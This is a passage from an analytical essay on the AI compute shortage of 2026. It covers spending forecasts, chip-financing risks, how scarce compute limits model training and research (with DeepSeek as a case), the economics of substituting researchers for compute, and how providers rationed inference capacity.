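| Year | Steady 2.2-fold growth | Growth with longer lead times |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $29 billion | $26 billion |
| 2027 | $63 billion | $45 billion |
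| 2028 | $138 billion | $73 billion |
| 2029 | $304 billion | $112 billion |
| 2030 | $670 billion | $165 billion |
| Total | About $1,200 billion | About $420 billion |

The two paths differ by about a tenth in 2026, which is less than the error in most estimates of AI spending, so a single year of data can't confirm or refute the forecast.

The data show no sharp slowdown in 2026. TSMC's revenue from high-performance computing grew by about 70% in the three quarters to September, close to doubling at an annual rate, although part of that came from higher prices. The five largest cloud companies have tripled their capital spending since 2024, or about 1.7-fold growth a year. That is slower than the 2.2-fold growth Epoch AI measured at OpenAI, but the cloud companies are much bigger and do not spend all their capital budgets on AI.

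Plans for later years are more informative because the paths separate then. OpenAI now projects spending about $750 billion on compute through 2030, according to The Indian Express' *‘Terrible’ to have RAM sitting in PCs*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. That is between the table's two totals and corresponds to growth of slightly under twofold a year. So OpenAI plans for some slowing, though less than Epoch AI's rule implies, and it may revise the plan again.

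Spending commitments made in 2026 are evidence against the premise that investors wait for returns. Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that the roughly $600 billion that four large technology companies planned to spend in 2026 would rent close to 50 gigawatts for a year, far more than they could switch on that year. He inferred that much of the money was for compute arriving later. In April, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, agreed to secure up to five gigawatts from Amazon, with nearly one gigawatt due by the end of the year. A company can't build that much from scratch in eight months, so Amazon had very likely begun spending well before the contract existed. When a cloud company builds ahead of demand, a developer can get capacity much sooner than the table suggests, and the cloud company carries the risk in the meantime.

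### Whether training runs can keep growing until 2030

Bengio and colleagues are more optimistic in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. They find that chip production is a real limit but unlikely to stop the largest training runs from growing at current rates until 2030.

The two forecasts differ partly because they cover different quantities. Epoch AI's covers all the compute a developer has, while Bengio and colleagues' covers the largest single training run. Final training runs use a small share of a developer's compute, so the compute used in a run can grow faster than the developer's total if chips are moved from other work. Epoch AI expects such shifts to keep training compute growing fivefold a year for one or two years after 2025.

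Fivefold annual growth could not easily last until 2030, because five years of it would be a 3,125-fold increase. Epoch AI's slower path raises a developer's spending about 13-fold over the same period, so the remaining factor of about 240 would have to come from cheaper computation, longer runs and a larger share of the developer's chips. On the steady path, the remaining factor is about 60. Both would be hard to achieve, but a factor of 240 would probably require a developer to give most of its chips to one run, leaving few for customers or experiments.

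The remaining disagreement is about money. Factories and construction determine whether enough chips and power could exist by 2030, but Epoch AI also asks whether investors will order them in time, before seeing what the previous generation earned. The more optimistic forecast is the better guide if cloud companies and developers keep committing years ahead, as they did in early 2026. If lenders and shareholders start demanding proof of returns first, spending will follow something closer to Epoch AI's path.

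### Money and double-counted demand

By the autumn, investors were asking for that proof. Chip shares had already fallen in September, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on companies to slow model development. The Korea Times' *Global AI stocks fall as industry chiefs call for slowing development* (2026) noted the industry's growing reliance on debt and on circular financing, in which suppliers fund their own customers. Nvidia, for example, expects developers backed by its own balance sheet to provide about a quarter of its business next year, according to Duprey. If one of them failed, Nvidia could lose a customer and its investment. In November the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to financial risk.

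The strain appeared first at companies that borrow to buy accelerators and rent them out. In October, according to Asianet Newsable's *Stocktwits AI Roundup*, some of CoreWeave's bonds fell below 80 cents on the dollar, a level investors widely treat as a sign of financial trouble. Chip shares fell 10% that week, even though TSMC and ASML had just reported strong demand. Nvidia lost 29% of its value in the month to mid-November.

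Shares fell again on 4 December, after a report that OpenAI's annualised revenue had stayed at $50 billion for two months, nearly 20% below its target for the quarter. NDTV Profit's *Is AI Boom Hitting A Wall?* cautions that slower growth at one customer does not automatically reduce chip orders across the industry. But slower growth does make it harder to raise money. OpenAI cut its latest fundraising target from $30 billion to at most $20 billion, according to Mint's *Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Intel shares tumble up to 14%*.

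Meanwhile, suppliers still reported more orders than they could fill. The memory maker Micron had commitments for over 75% of its shipments in the 2027 financial year, and AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said demand exceeded supply.

Altman questioned how much of that demand was real. At an event held by the news outlet Semafor on 16 November, he said that many companies now made AI chips and that each was making plans with manufacturers, "assuming that we're going to buy all of their chips" (quoted by Duprey). He had reportedly made a similar point about memory to Samsung's managers (Dobler, 2026, *Altman warnt Samsung vor doppelt gezählter KI-Nachfrage*).

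格隆汇's *奥特曼：芯片厂商在高估OpenAI需求* (2026) gives more of Altman's explanation of why he thinks chipmakers are overestimating OpenAI's demand. For a long time, AI chips came from essentially one supplier, which could ask companies like OpenAI what they expected to need and work out roughly how many wafers to order. Now several suppliers make the same calculation about the same customers. If OpenAI wants ten gigawatts of chips and three suppliers each plan to sell it six, TSMC and the memory makers receive requests for eighteen. Altman added that underlying demand was solid, but that OpenAI could not buy every supplier's full output and did not need to.

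The remark fits oddly with his long campaign for more chip and memory capacity, but suppliers can be unable to meet real demand even when the orders they receive overstate it. Wei's doubts about the combined forecasts of TSMC's customers imply much the same thing. Altman also has an interest here, since a buyer gains when suppliers believe they are competing for its business.

His own company, OpenAI, announced partnerships totalling more than 30 gigawatts in 2025. Dwarkesh Patel puts the cost of renting one gigawatt at $10 billion to $13 billion a year. At that rate, 30 gigawatts would cost $300 billion to $390 billion a year, or six to eight times OpenAI's revenue in November 2026. But the partnerships run over several years, and some of the gigawatts may be counted in more than one deal, because a cloud company's data centre also needs a chipmaker's chips.

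### Why fear of a glut prolongs a shortage

A supplier that doubts its order book builds less than its customers ask for, even while it is turning them away. Suppose a unit of new capacity earns a profit *p* if customers use it and makes a loss *l* if it stands idle. The supplier should keep building until the chance that customers will use the last unit falls to

*l* ÷ (*p* + *l*)

If an idle unit loses twice what a busy one earns, the supplier stops building while there is still a two-in-three chance that demand will exceed its capacity, so a shortage is the most likely outcome of a sensible plan. High prices in a shortage raise *p* and favour more building, but a new plant also lowers the price of everything the supplier already sells, which partly offsets that incentive.

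Long lead times make the caution worse. If demand might grow either twofold or threefold a year, the high forecast is 2.25 times the low one after two years and almost eight times after five. A company building a fab has to guess where demand will fall in that range, while one renting GPUs for a month needs no such forecast.

Developers face the same choice when they reserve compute. In February, The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei suggests OpenAI doesn't "really understand the risks"* reported on an interview in which Amodei described the risk to Anthropic, whose revenue had grown roughly tenfold a year. He said that if Anthropic ordered $1 trillion of compute for the end of 2027 and its revenue turned out to be $800 billion, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. Growing fivefold instead of tenfold, or reaching the expected revenue a year late, would be enough to bankrupt it.

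Anthropic has nevertheless made a commitment it can't cancel to spend about $800 billion on compute over ten years, according to Tom's Guide's *Sam Altman says your laptop RAM is a 'terrible allocation'*, which cites the company's filing for its stock-market listing. That averages $80 billion a year, against revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Spreading the commitment over a decade makes it much safer than Amodei's example, but the company still needs to keep growing quickly.

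Contracts like these encourage suppliers to build, because the customer takes over part of *l*. A government could take it over instead. Altman said OpenAI discussed federal loan guarantees for chip plants in 2025 (The Star, *OpenAI discussed government loan guarantees for chip plants, not data centers*, 2025). A guarantee would get more plants built, but taxpayers would bear part of the loss if demand never came.

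Some Chinese data centres have already stood idle, but outside China a glut is still only a risk. The risk is greatest for fabs and data centres ordered now and finished in 2028 or later, because their owners can't easily cancel them if demand weakens first. If suppliers postpone those projects because they are worried about share prices and borrowing costs, a glut becomes less likely and the shortage lasts longer.

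## How a compute shortage limits training and research

A developer that can't get enough chips has to divide the ones it has among answering users' requests, running experiments and training its next model. Users notice a shortage at once, but the damage to research takes months to appear, as a model that is smaller, less thoroughly tested or released later than the developer wanted.

### Why one run can't have all the chips

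OpenAI used to train each new generation of its GPT models with roughly 100 times as much compute as the last. At that rate, GPT-5, released in summer 2025, would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute for it than for GPT-4.5, which came out a few months earlier.

Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, estimated in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. A training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have occupied about half of them for three months, which he called "pretty irresponsible". By one estimate, OpenAI needed 44% of its compute to serve users, so the run would have left about 30,000 GPUs for all of the company's experiments and post-training.

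Even that assumes very efficient use of the chips. Half the fleet, running at an H100's peak speed for 90 days, would do 1.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP, so OpenAI would have needed a model FLOP utilisation (MFU, the share of peak speed that goes to useful work) above 50%. At an MFU of 35%, it would have needed about 370,000 GPUs, or three quarters of the fleet.

OpenAI also had less reason to want such a run. GPT-4.5, a very large model, disappointed many people, and You believes that OpenAI considered it worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. Researchers had also found that post-training could improve models more cheaply. It is therefore hard to say how large GPT-5 would have been if OpenAI had owned twice as many GPUs.

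The old pattern of a hundredfold increase every two years could not have lasted in any case. It required capacity to grow tenfold a year, which You considers unrealistic, and OpenAI's compute grew only about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025.

### Where research compute goes

Final training runs use only a small part of R&D compute, from about a tenth at OpenAI to just under a quarter at MiniMax. Denain and Wu could estimate this fraction for MiniMax and Z.ai, both Chinese companies, because the two went public in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to disclose their spending. Z.ai spent $216 million on R&D compute over a year and MiniMax spent $141 million, while OpenAI spent about $5 billion in 2024.

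The companies don't publish the cost of their final runs, so Denain and Wu estimated the FLOP behind each released model and converted it into dollars:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × MFU × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

At an MFU of 25% and a price of $2 per chip-hour, 10²⁴ FLOP on a chip with the H100's peak speed costs about $2.2 million. But MFU in pretraining could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 35%, and the price anywhere from $1.50 to $3.00, so the same run could cost from $1.2 million to $5.6 million. Denain and Wu repeated the calculation 50,000 times with random values from ranges like these and reported the median.

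MiniMax's share is higher largely because of Hailuo 02, a video model that accounts for about 40% of the company's estimated training compute. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%, which is somewhat too low because the total still includes the research behind those models. Still, all three companies could plausibly have used between a tenth and a fifth of their R&D compute on final runs.

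Most of the remaining compute goes to working out how to do the final training run. A developer has to choose a model design, a mixture of data and dozens of settings, and a choice that helps a small model may not help a large one. Researchers therefore try many ideas at small scale, repeat the promising ones at larger scale, and test the combination of those that still work before starting the final run. The industry calls the later trials "derisking runs", and Epoch AI leaves them out of its figure for final runs.

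Suppose, for illustration, that a final training run uses 100 units of compute. Fifty small trials at 1 unit each use 50, ten medium trials at 10 units each use 100, and two half-size rehearsals use another 100. The final run is then 29% of the total, which excludes compute for synthetic data, abandoned models and failed ideas.

Because of this split, most of a large compute shortfall has to come out of experiments. If a developer with 100 units of R&D compute loses half of it but protects a final run that uses 10, its experiments fall from 90 units to 40, a cut of 56%. Cancelling the final run instead would make up only 10 of the 50 lost units.

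Running AI agents also uses chips needed for training and other research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute used to run its own coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI did not give the starting share, which may have been tiny, but models now do some of the company's research work, and running them takes chips.

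### From fewer chips to a weaker model

Pretraining takes about 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, so a developer with less compute has to train a smaller model or use less data. Either choice makes the model worse at predicting text, and a developer that has run few experiments is also more likely to divide its compute badly between model size and data.

A compute shortage also limits post-training. In reinforcement learning, it means fewer attempts, fewer kinds of task, or shorter chains of reasoning in each attempt. Reflection AI used about 135,000 GPU-days to pretrain Beam and about 290,000 for the model's main reinforcement-learning campaign. Most of that reinforcement-learning work is inference, so it competes with paying users for chips with fast memory.

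The slowest effect of a compute shortage is on researchers' judgement. They develop it by testing ideas and seeing which ones fail, so those who wait weeks for GPUs get fewer chances to learn. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, considers this the main reason that Chinese researchers as a group are behind American ones.

### Liang's account of the gap with the United States

Liang made that argument at a meeting with investors in May 2026, according to a machine transcription that later circulated online. DeepSeek has not confirmed the transcription. Fan and Li (2026) report in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* that the company suspended its next fundraising partly because online reports of Liang's comments had frustrated him, so some such meeting very probably took place.

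Zhang reports in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* that Liang attributed all the visible differences in talent, models and applications between China and the United States to differences in computing power. He said DeepSeek was about 12 to 18 months behind the American leaders while using about a twentieth of their compute. The largest American models had about 800 billion active parameters, and the largest Chinese ones had tens of billions.

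Training at the American scale would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950s, not counting any for research. DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series GPUs, most of which had arrived in the previous two months. Spending all of its new funding, more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), would not have been enough.

Liang gave no source for the 800 billion figure, but his chip estimate is reasonable. Suppose DeepSeek trained such a model on as many tokens as Reflection AI used for Beam, with chips that did as much useful work as Beam's. The run would need 6 × 23.8 trillion × 800 billion, or about 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and 50,000 chips would finish it in about 85 days. If "H-series" means the H100, DeepSeek's existing fleet would take 16 months at the same efficiency. That fleet could train a model with 50 billion active parameters in one month, or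 one with 150 billion in three.

Those results match what Liang told investors about his plans. He said he sets a model's size by how many chips he has, and has never settled on a size because he thought it was big enough. He hoped to begin training a model with about 150 billion active parameters at the end of 2026 or in 2027. DeepSeek could manage a much larger run, but it could not do enough research beforehand to make the run worthwhile. He also complained that China spreads its chips over too many companies doing the same work, while the United States concentrates its chips in about three companies.

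The length of the lag is less certain than it appears in Zhang's summary. Within a few sentences of the record, Liang gives it as 12 months, then 12 to 18 months, then 6 to 12 months, and finally rounds it to two years.

A rough calculation can test whether a twentyfold compute shortage would produce a lag of about this length. Cunningham and colleagues collected estimates that the stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year and that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to about a third each year. Together, these trends increase the leaders' effective compute about tenfold a year. At that rate, a twentyfold gap would put DeepSeek about 16 months behind if its algorithms were as good as the leaders'.

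That is within Liang's range and supports his claim that chips account for most of the gap. But a company with worse algorithms could also end up 16 months behind by training on the outputs of American models.

Liang described two areas in which chips were not the main constraint. He said that DeepSeek trailed in post-training mainly because it had too little high-quality data written or checked by experts. It had started collecting such data later than its American rivals, and neither money nor chips could shorten the time needed to catch up. Half of his core researchers were labelling data. He also said that research on continual learning, meaning models that keep learning after release, needed few chips. Nobody had yet found a method that worked, so the research needed ideas.

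### How far ideas can replace chips

DeepSeek is the usual example of a company using ideas to make up for a shortage of chips. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1, its reasoning model of January 2025, with about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI used ten times as much for o1, the first reasoning model, though this rests on assumptions about which base model OpenAI used.

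Gains like this accumulate quickly. Between 2019 and 2026, the compute needed to train a model to predict text as well as GPT-2 fell about 700-fold, or about 2.6-fold a year, according to Cunningham and colleagues. In a public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers cut the time to train a small language model on fixed hardware from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 steps. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that each 1% gain in speed took the volunteers about 16 hours of work, most of it on ideas that failed. Chips were hardly a limit, because each experiment took only minutes.

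These examples show that ideas can reduce the compute a given result requires, but they don't necessarily close a gap between two companies, because the company with more chips can use the same ideas. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers three ways that companies with about a tenth of the leaders' compute might compensate, and evaluates each by whether it helps them much more than it helps the leaders.

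Companies short of compute could try to invent better algorithms faster than the leaders. Scarcity encourages them to use compute more efficiently, and DeepSeek has produced methods that other companies adopted. But testing an algorithm takes compute, and the leading companies pay researchers more. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice what they would at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Some algorithms also help more at larger scale. One study that Cunningham and colleagues cite found that pretraining efficiency improved 2.5-fold a year at the scale of the leading models, but only 1.5-fold at small scale.

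Companies short of compute could copy the leaders' discoveries. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-folding model, within seven months of its release, and several companies built reasoning models within months of o1. But copying takes time, and meanwhile the leaders make further progress and can copy in return. If copying removed the need for experiments, followers would put a much larger share of their R&D compute into final training runs than the leaders do. Z.ai doesn't, and MiniMax does only if its video model is included in the final runs.

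The last option is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. It helps the poorer company most, since the richer one has already paid for the knowledge. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of distilling its models. Epoch AI notes that MiniMax may have collected around 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude, while developers have distilled R1 with only about 4 billion.

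How well distillation works depends on the size of the student model. R1 has 37 billion active parameters and scores 71.5% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Distilled models also tend to do better on familiar benchmarks than on tasks that require broad knowledge.

Epoch AI concludes that distillation might save a company several-fold in compute, but probably not tenfold. It therefore probably doesn't explain all of DeepSeek's reported twentyfold gap. Competitors can also distill only the models they can access, and the leading companies now keep their strongest models in-house for a time.

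### Substitutes or complements

Economists take a more general approach to how far ideas can replace chips, treating research as a production process with two inputs, labour and compute, and asking how easily one can replace the other.

The elasticity of an output with respect to an input is the percentage by which the output changes when the input rises by 1%. If 1% more compute lets a laboratory do 0.6% more research, the elasticity of research with respect to compute is 0.6. The elasticity of substitution measures how readily one input can replace another. If compute becomes 1% more expensive relative to researchers and laboratories respond by raising their ratio of researchers to compute by 2%, the elasticity of substitution is 2. Economists call inputs substitutes when this elasticity is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. At zero, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like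 the dies and memory in an accelerator.

A common formula for research output, with equal weight on labour *L* and compute *E*, is

output = (½*L*^ρ + ½*E*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/elasticity of substitution

When the elasticity is exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of *L* × *E*. The table starts from an output of 1 and shows how output changes when one input changes.

| Change | Elasticity 0.5 (complements) | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 (substitutes) |
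|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the researchers, same compute | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times the researchers, same compute | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |
| Same researchers, one-twentieth of the compute | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.37 |

If compute and researchers are complements, adding researchers can at most double output, and a laboratory in DeepSeek's position does a tenth as much research as its rivals. If they are substitutes, it does more than a third as much, and hiring can make up a good part of the difference.

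Published estimates don't settle which case is right. In 2025, two of Cunningham's co-authors, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, tried to measure the elasticity from how laboratories responded to changes in the relative price of labour and compute. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

The effect of a compute shortage on research depends on how large experiments have to be, which nobody outside the laboratories knows. If small trials are informative, researchers can always do useful work with the chips they have. But if each trial must use a fixed fraction of the compute in the largest training run, trials need more compute as those runs grow. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year and the stock of chips about 3.3-fold, so the number of such trials a typical laboratory could run would fall by about a quarter every year.

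Laboratory budgets offer indirect evidence of how much a compute shortage slows research. A laboratory that spends well shifts money between staff and compute until an extra dollar on either yields the same progress. At that point, each input's share of the budget equals its elasticity. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If compute makes up most of the rest, losing 10% of it would reduce research effort by roughly 7%. This calculation works for small changes but is little guide to a twentyfold gap, where the effect depends on the elasticity of substitution between staff and compute.

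Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. If doubling both helps far more than the two separate gains would suggest, the inputs are complements. A better test would be to randomly assign teams different amounts of each, but it would be expensive.

AI agents make the question more pressing because they may soon supply very large amounts of research labour. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that progress would speed itself up without additional chips or people if each one-point rise in a model's score on Epoch AI's capability index raised R&D productivity by at least 15%. They put the current figure at about 9% and rising.

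METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated Anthropic and found that the company's AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the increase to AI's contribution to research and saw no bottleneck that would stop it. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks from the published version. Anthropic was also adding compute during this period, so the finding can't show how much AI researchers would achieve with a fixed number of chips.

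### What the faster progress of 2026 owes to compute

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November, reports the log-perplexity, or pretraining loss, of the company's base models going back to GPT-3.5. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token in text it hasn't seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics. If the figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability a model gave the correct next token rose from about 37% for GPT-3.5 to about 47% for the model at 0.76.

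Pretraining loss has fallen very unevenly. The data points in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* show little change between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then a steep drop starting with GPT-5.3. METR calculated from the same data, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Scaling laws, formulas relating loss to compute, would predict a slowdown, because each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less than the one before.

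More chips alone can't easily explain a sevenfold change of pace. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. But its compute had already been growing at a similar or higher rate for two years while the loss barely changed.

A delayed effect of the earlier growth is a more plausible explanation. While its fleet grew, the company limited the size of its pretraining runs and used the chips for other work. Once it returned to larger runs, several years of added hardware and research could have lowered the loss within a few months. In 2025, Epoch AI predicted such a rebound in training compute.

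OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to "long term research and compute investments" and less to automation, but it doesn't separate the effect of research from that of compute. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity and quoted by thezvi, thought that much of the recent speed-up in AI research came from using compute more efficiently. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of measurement. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could distort comparisons between models from before and after the change, but would not explain a drop that began with GPT-5.3.

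The loss also leaves out post-training, which produced most of OpenAI's visible progress between 2023 and late 2025. A developer short of chips could therefore have kept up for a while by copying reasoning methods, roughly as DeepSeek did with R1. Keeping up is harder when the leaders' gains come from pretraining again, because a competitor has to pay for its own large training run even if it knows the method.

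In October, Google DeepMind attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to extra compute and organisational investment, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). The company found no significant speed-up in its overall progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. This fits the view that compute and labour are complements, in which case automating coding without adding compute should do little to speed up progress. But one company's explanation of one model is weak evidence, and organisational investment could mean more researchers as well as better management.

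Cunningham and colleagues ask developers to publish the training compute of models released since 2024, for which good estimates are scarce. Outsiders could compare those figures with the loss record to better estimate how much of the fall in loss came from larger training runs and how much from better algorithms.

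## How a compute shortage limits serving users

A developer can postpone a training run, but users expect an answer within seconds, so the developer needs enough chips for its busiest hours. If it has too few, it must slow users down, turn some away or charge more, and AI companies did all three in 2026.

### From tokens to chips

The number of chips a service needs depends on how much text it produces and how fast each chip works:

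chips = tokens per day ÷ 86,400 seconds ÷ tokens per chip per second × (peak load ÷ average load)

LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) gives measured speeds for the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed for sale in China. DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro, DeepSeek's flagship model, has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active (DeepSeek, 2026). The last column of the table shows a trillion output tokens a day, or 11.6 million a second, divided by each speed.

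| Length of each conversation | Conversations per GPU | Tokens per second, per GPU | Tokens per second, per user | GPUs for a trillion tokens a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 8 | 418 | 52 | 27,700 |
| 4,000 tokens | 32 | 703 | 22 | 16,500 |
| 128,000 tokens | 16 | 488 | 30 | 23,700 |
| 1 million tokens | 4 | 177 | 44 | 65,200 |

When more users share a GPU, it generates more tokens in total, but each user waits longer. A provider needs almost 70% more GPUs to give every user 52 tokens per second instead of 22.

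Memory limits how many long conversations a chip can serve at once. An H20 in this setup can hold the key-value caches of only four conversations of a million tokens each. Before the engineers compressed the model's parameters and trimmed the cache, the chip could hold one and generated 27 tokens per second.

These figures cover only writing. If users send eight tokens for each one they receive, the service also has to read 93 million tokens per second. The best reading speed LMSYS measured was about 1,060 tokens per second per GPU, so reading would take another 88,000 GPUs.

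The H20 is especially slow at reading prompts, which depends on arithmetic speed. Nvidia's newer B300 has about 46 times its peak arithmetic speed at the precisions LMSYS compared, but only 1.67 times its memory bandwidth. The B300 was 1.42 times faster when writing for a single user. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that a rack of 72 GB200s, also recent Nvidia chips, writes about 400,000 tokens per second while also reading the prompts. At that rate, 29 racks, or about 2,100 GPUs, could do the work of 104,000 H20s, though Epoch AI assumed a model with a third fewer active parameters.

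Load also changes during the day. If the busiest hours bring twice the average load, the service needs twice as many chips as the average load requires, and half its capacity goes unused on average. Training avoids this problem because it runs continuously, as compute researcher Lennart Heim points out in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*.

Epoch AI estimated that if all 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 served only a trillion-parameter model, they could generate 20 billion tokens per second for prompts of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million for prompts of 128,000. It put demand between 200 million and 4 billion tokens per second, so there could have been plenty of capacity for short prompts and too little for long ones.

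Demand appeared to be growing about tenfold a year and capacity 3.4-fold. The demand figure is rough because it comes from counts that mix large and small models, and because providers changed their prices over the period. Developers can meet some of the demand with smaller models, which improve quickly.

### Why agents multiply demand

A chatbot usually answers a question in one pass, but an agent works in steps, and its software sends the model the whole conversation so far at every step. If an agent starts with 5,000 tokens and adds 2,000 at each of 50 steps, the model receives 2.7 million tokens of input over the task, more than 300 times as many as for a single question of 8,000 tokens.

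About 2.6 million of those tokens repeat earlier steps, so the provider can read them from a cache. Caixin Global's *Tech Brief (Aug. 14)* (2026) gives DeepSeek's daytime prices per million tokens as 0.3 yuan for cached input, 9 yuan for new input and 27 yuan for output. At those prices the task costs about 2.4 yuan, or 24 times as much as one question with a 1,000-token answer. Without the cache it would cost about 25 yuan. But the provider has to store the cache between steps, and memory is already scarce.

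People can also leave several agents running at once. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month. Epoch AI inferred from this that they used about a million output tokens per employee per day, roughly six times what a person could read in eight hours at 250 words a minute. Vlad Galabov of the research firm Omdia, quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges ‘Bubble’ Narrative* (2026), said demand is limited only "by how many bots we decide to spin".

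### Rationing in 2026

In November 2025 Google's infrastructure chief, Amin Vahdat, told staff that the company had to double its serving capacity every six months, according to Fortune (2025). Demand rose even faster at some companies in early 2026. Hindustan Times reports that weekly traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, quadrupled between January and March.

Anthropic first tried to move its users to quieter hours. From 13 to 28 March it doubled their allowance outside the weekday peak of 5 to 11 a.m. Pacific time, according to its help page *Claude March 2026 usage promotion* (2026). On 26 March it also made the five-hour allowance run out faster during the peak for free, Pro and Max users. Thariq Shihipar, an Anthropic engineer, said the change was "to manage growing demand for Claude", according to TechRadar's *Claude is limiting usage more aggressively during peak hours*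 (2026). He expected about 7% of users to hit limits they would not have hit before. Weekly limits stayed the same, which suggests Anthropic was short of chips mainly at the peak. Its service was still down for around 30 minutes a day in April.

Anthropic lifted the restriction once it had secured more chips. On 6 May it announced in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* that within the month it would take all the capacity of the Colossus 1 data centre, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. The same day it doubled the five-hour limits on its coding tool, Claude Code, for paying users and ended the peak-hour reduction for Pro and Max accounts. This is strong evidence that a shortage of chips had been the limiting factor.

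OpenAI announced in late March that it would close Sora, its video generator. Its explanation began "As we focus and compute demand grows", according to AI World's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026). Tech Newsday's *OpenAI cuts Sora with $1M-a-day costs to free up resources* (2026) put Sora's operating cost at about $1 million a day. A year at that rate would be less than 1% of OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026, so closing Sora can't have eased the shortage much. Weak revenue probably mattered too, since Field (2026) reported in *Why OpenAI killed Sora* that Sora used a great deal of compute without earning enough to justify it.

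GitHub, which Microsoft owns, stopped accepting new subscribers to most individual plans for its Copilot coding assistant on 20 April. It also tightened usage limits and removed Anthropic's Opus models from the cheaper Pro plan. GitHub said that agents working for long periods, often in parallel, used far more resources than it had designed its plans for, and that service would get worse for everyone if it didn't act. It added that a handful of requests could now cost more than a plan's monthly price. GitHub therefore had a pricing problem too, and on 1 June it switched to billing by tokens. It began reopening sign-ups on 17 June.

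In March, Google told Meta that it could not supply all the Gemini capacity Meta wanted, according to a Financial Times report of 28 June summarised in The Star's *Google caps Meta’s use of Gemini AI, Financial Times reports* (2026). Google also restricted other customers, but Meta was hit hardest. Some of Meta's projects fell behind, and it told employees to save tokens. Neither company would comment to the newspaper, but Quartz (2026) notes that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had acknowledged that compute shortages were holding back cloud revenue.

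Google was renting 110,000 Nvidia GPUs from SpaceX for $920 million a month, according to AI Central's *Sold Out* (2026). That is about $11.50 per GPU per hour.

Customers who couldn't get new chips rented old ones, so rents rose sharply even for Nvidia's H100, launched in 2022. Galabov estimated that the price of Nvidia computing time had risen about 48% "in recent months". Amazon had nearly sold out of access to its own Trainium2 chips by April.

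Most of these companies limited use before they raised prices. Heim thought they preferred this because it let everyone keep some access, and he expected them to raise prices eventually.

### DeepSeek's wait for Huawei's supernodes

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April, the same day Huawei announced that it had adapted its Ascend machines to run the model. Chow and Chen reported in *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China’s AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model* that DeepSeek warned V4's throughput would remain limited until the second half of the year, when Huawei's Ascend 950PR supernodes would "ship at scale".

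The H20 measurements help explain why DeepSeek was waiting for supernodes. When LMSYS spread V4-Pro over 32 GPUs instead of 16, each GPU stored less of the model and could hold twice as many long conversations. Supernodes make it practical to spread the model over even more GPUs.

DeepSeek then changed its prices twice. These are the rates for V4-Pro in yuan per million tokens:

| | Cached input | New input | Output |
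|---|---|---|---|
| Original price | 0.1 | 12 | 24 |
| After the 75% cut | 0.025 | 3 | 6 |
| From mid-August, peak hours | 0.3 | 9 | 27 |
| From mid-August, other hours | 0.15 | 4.5 | 13.5 |

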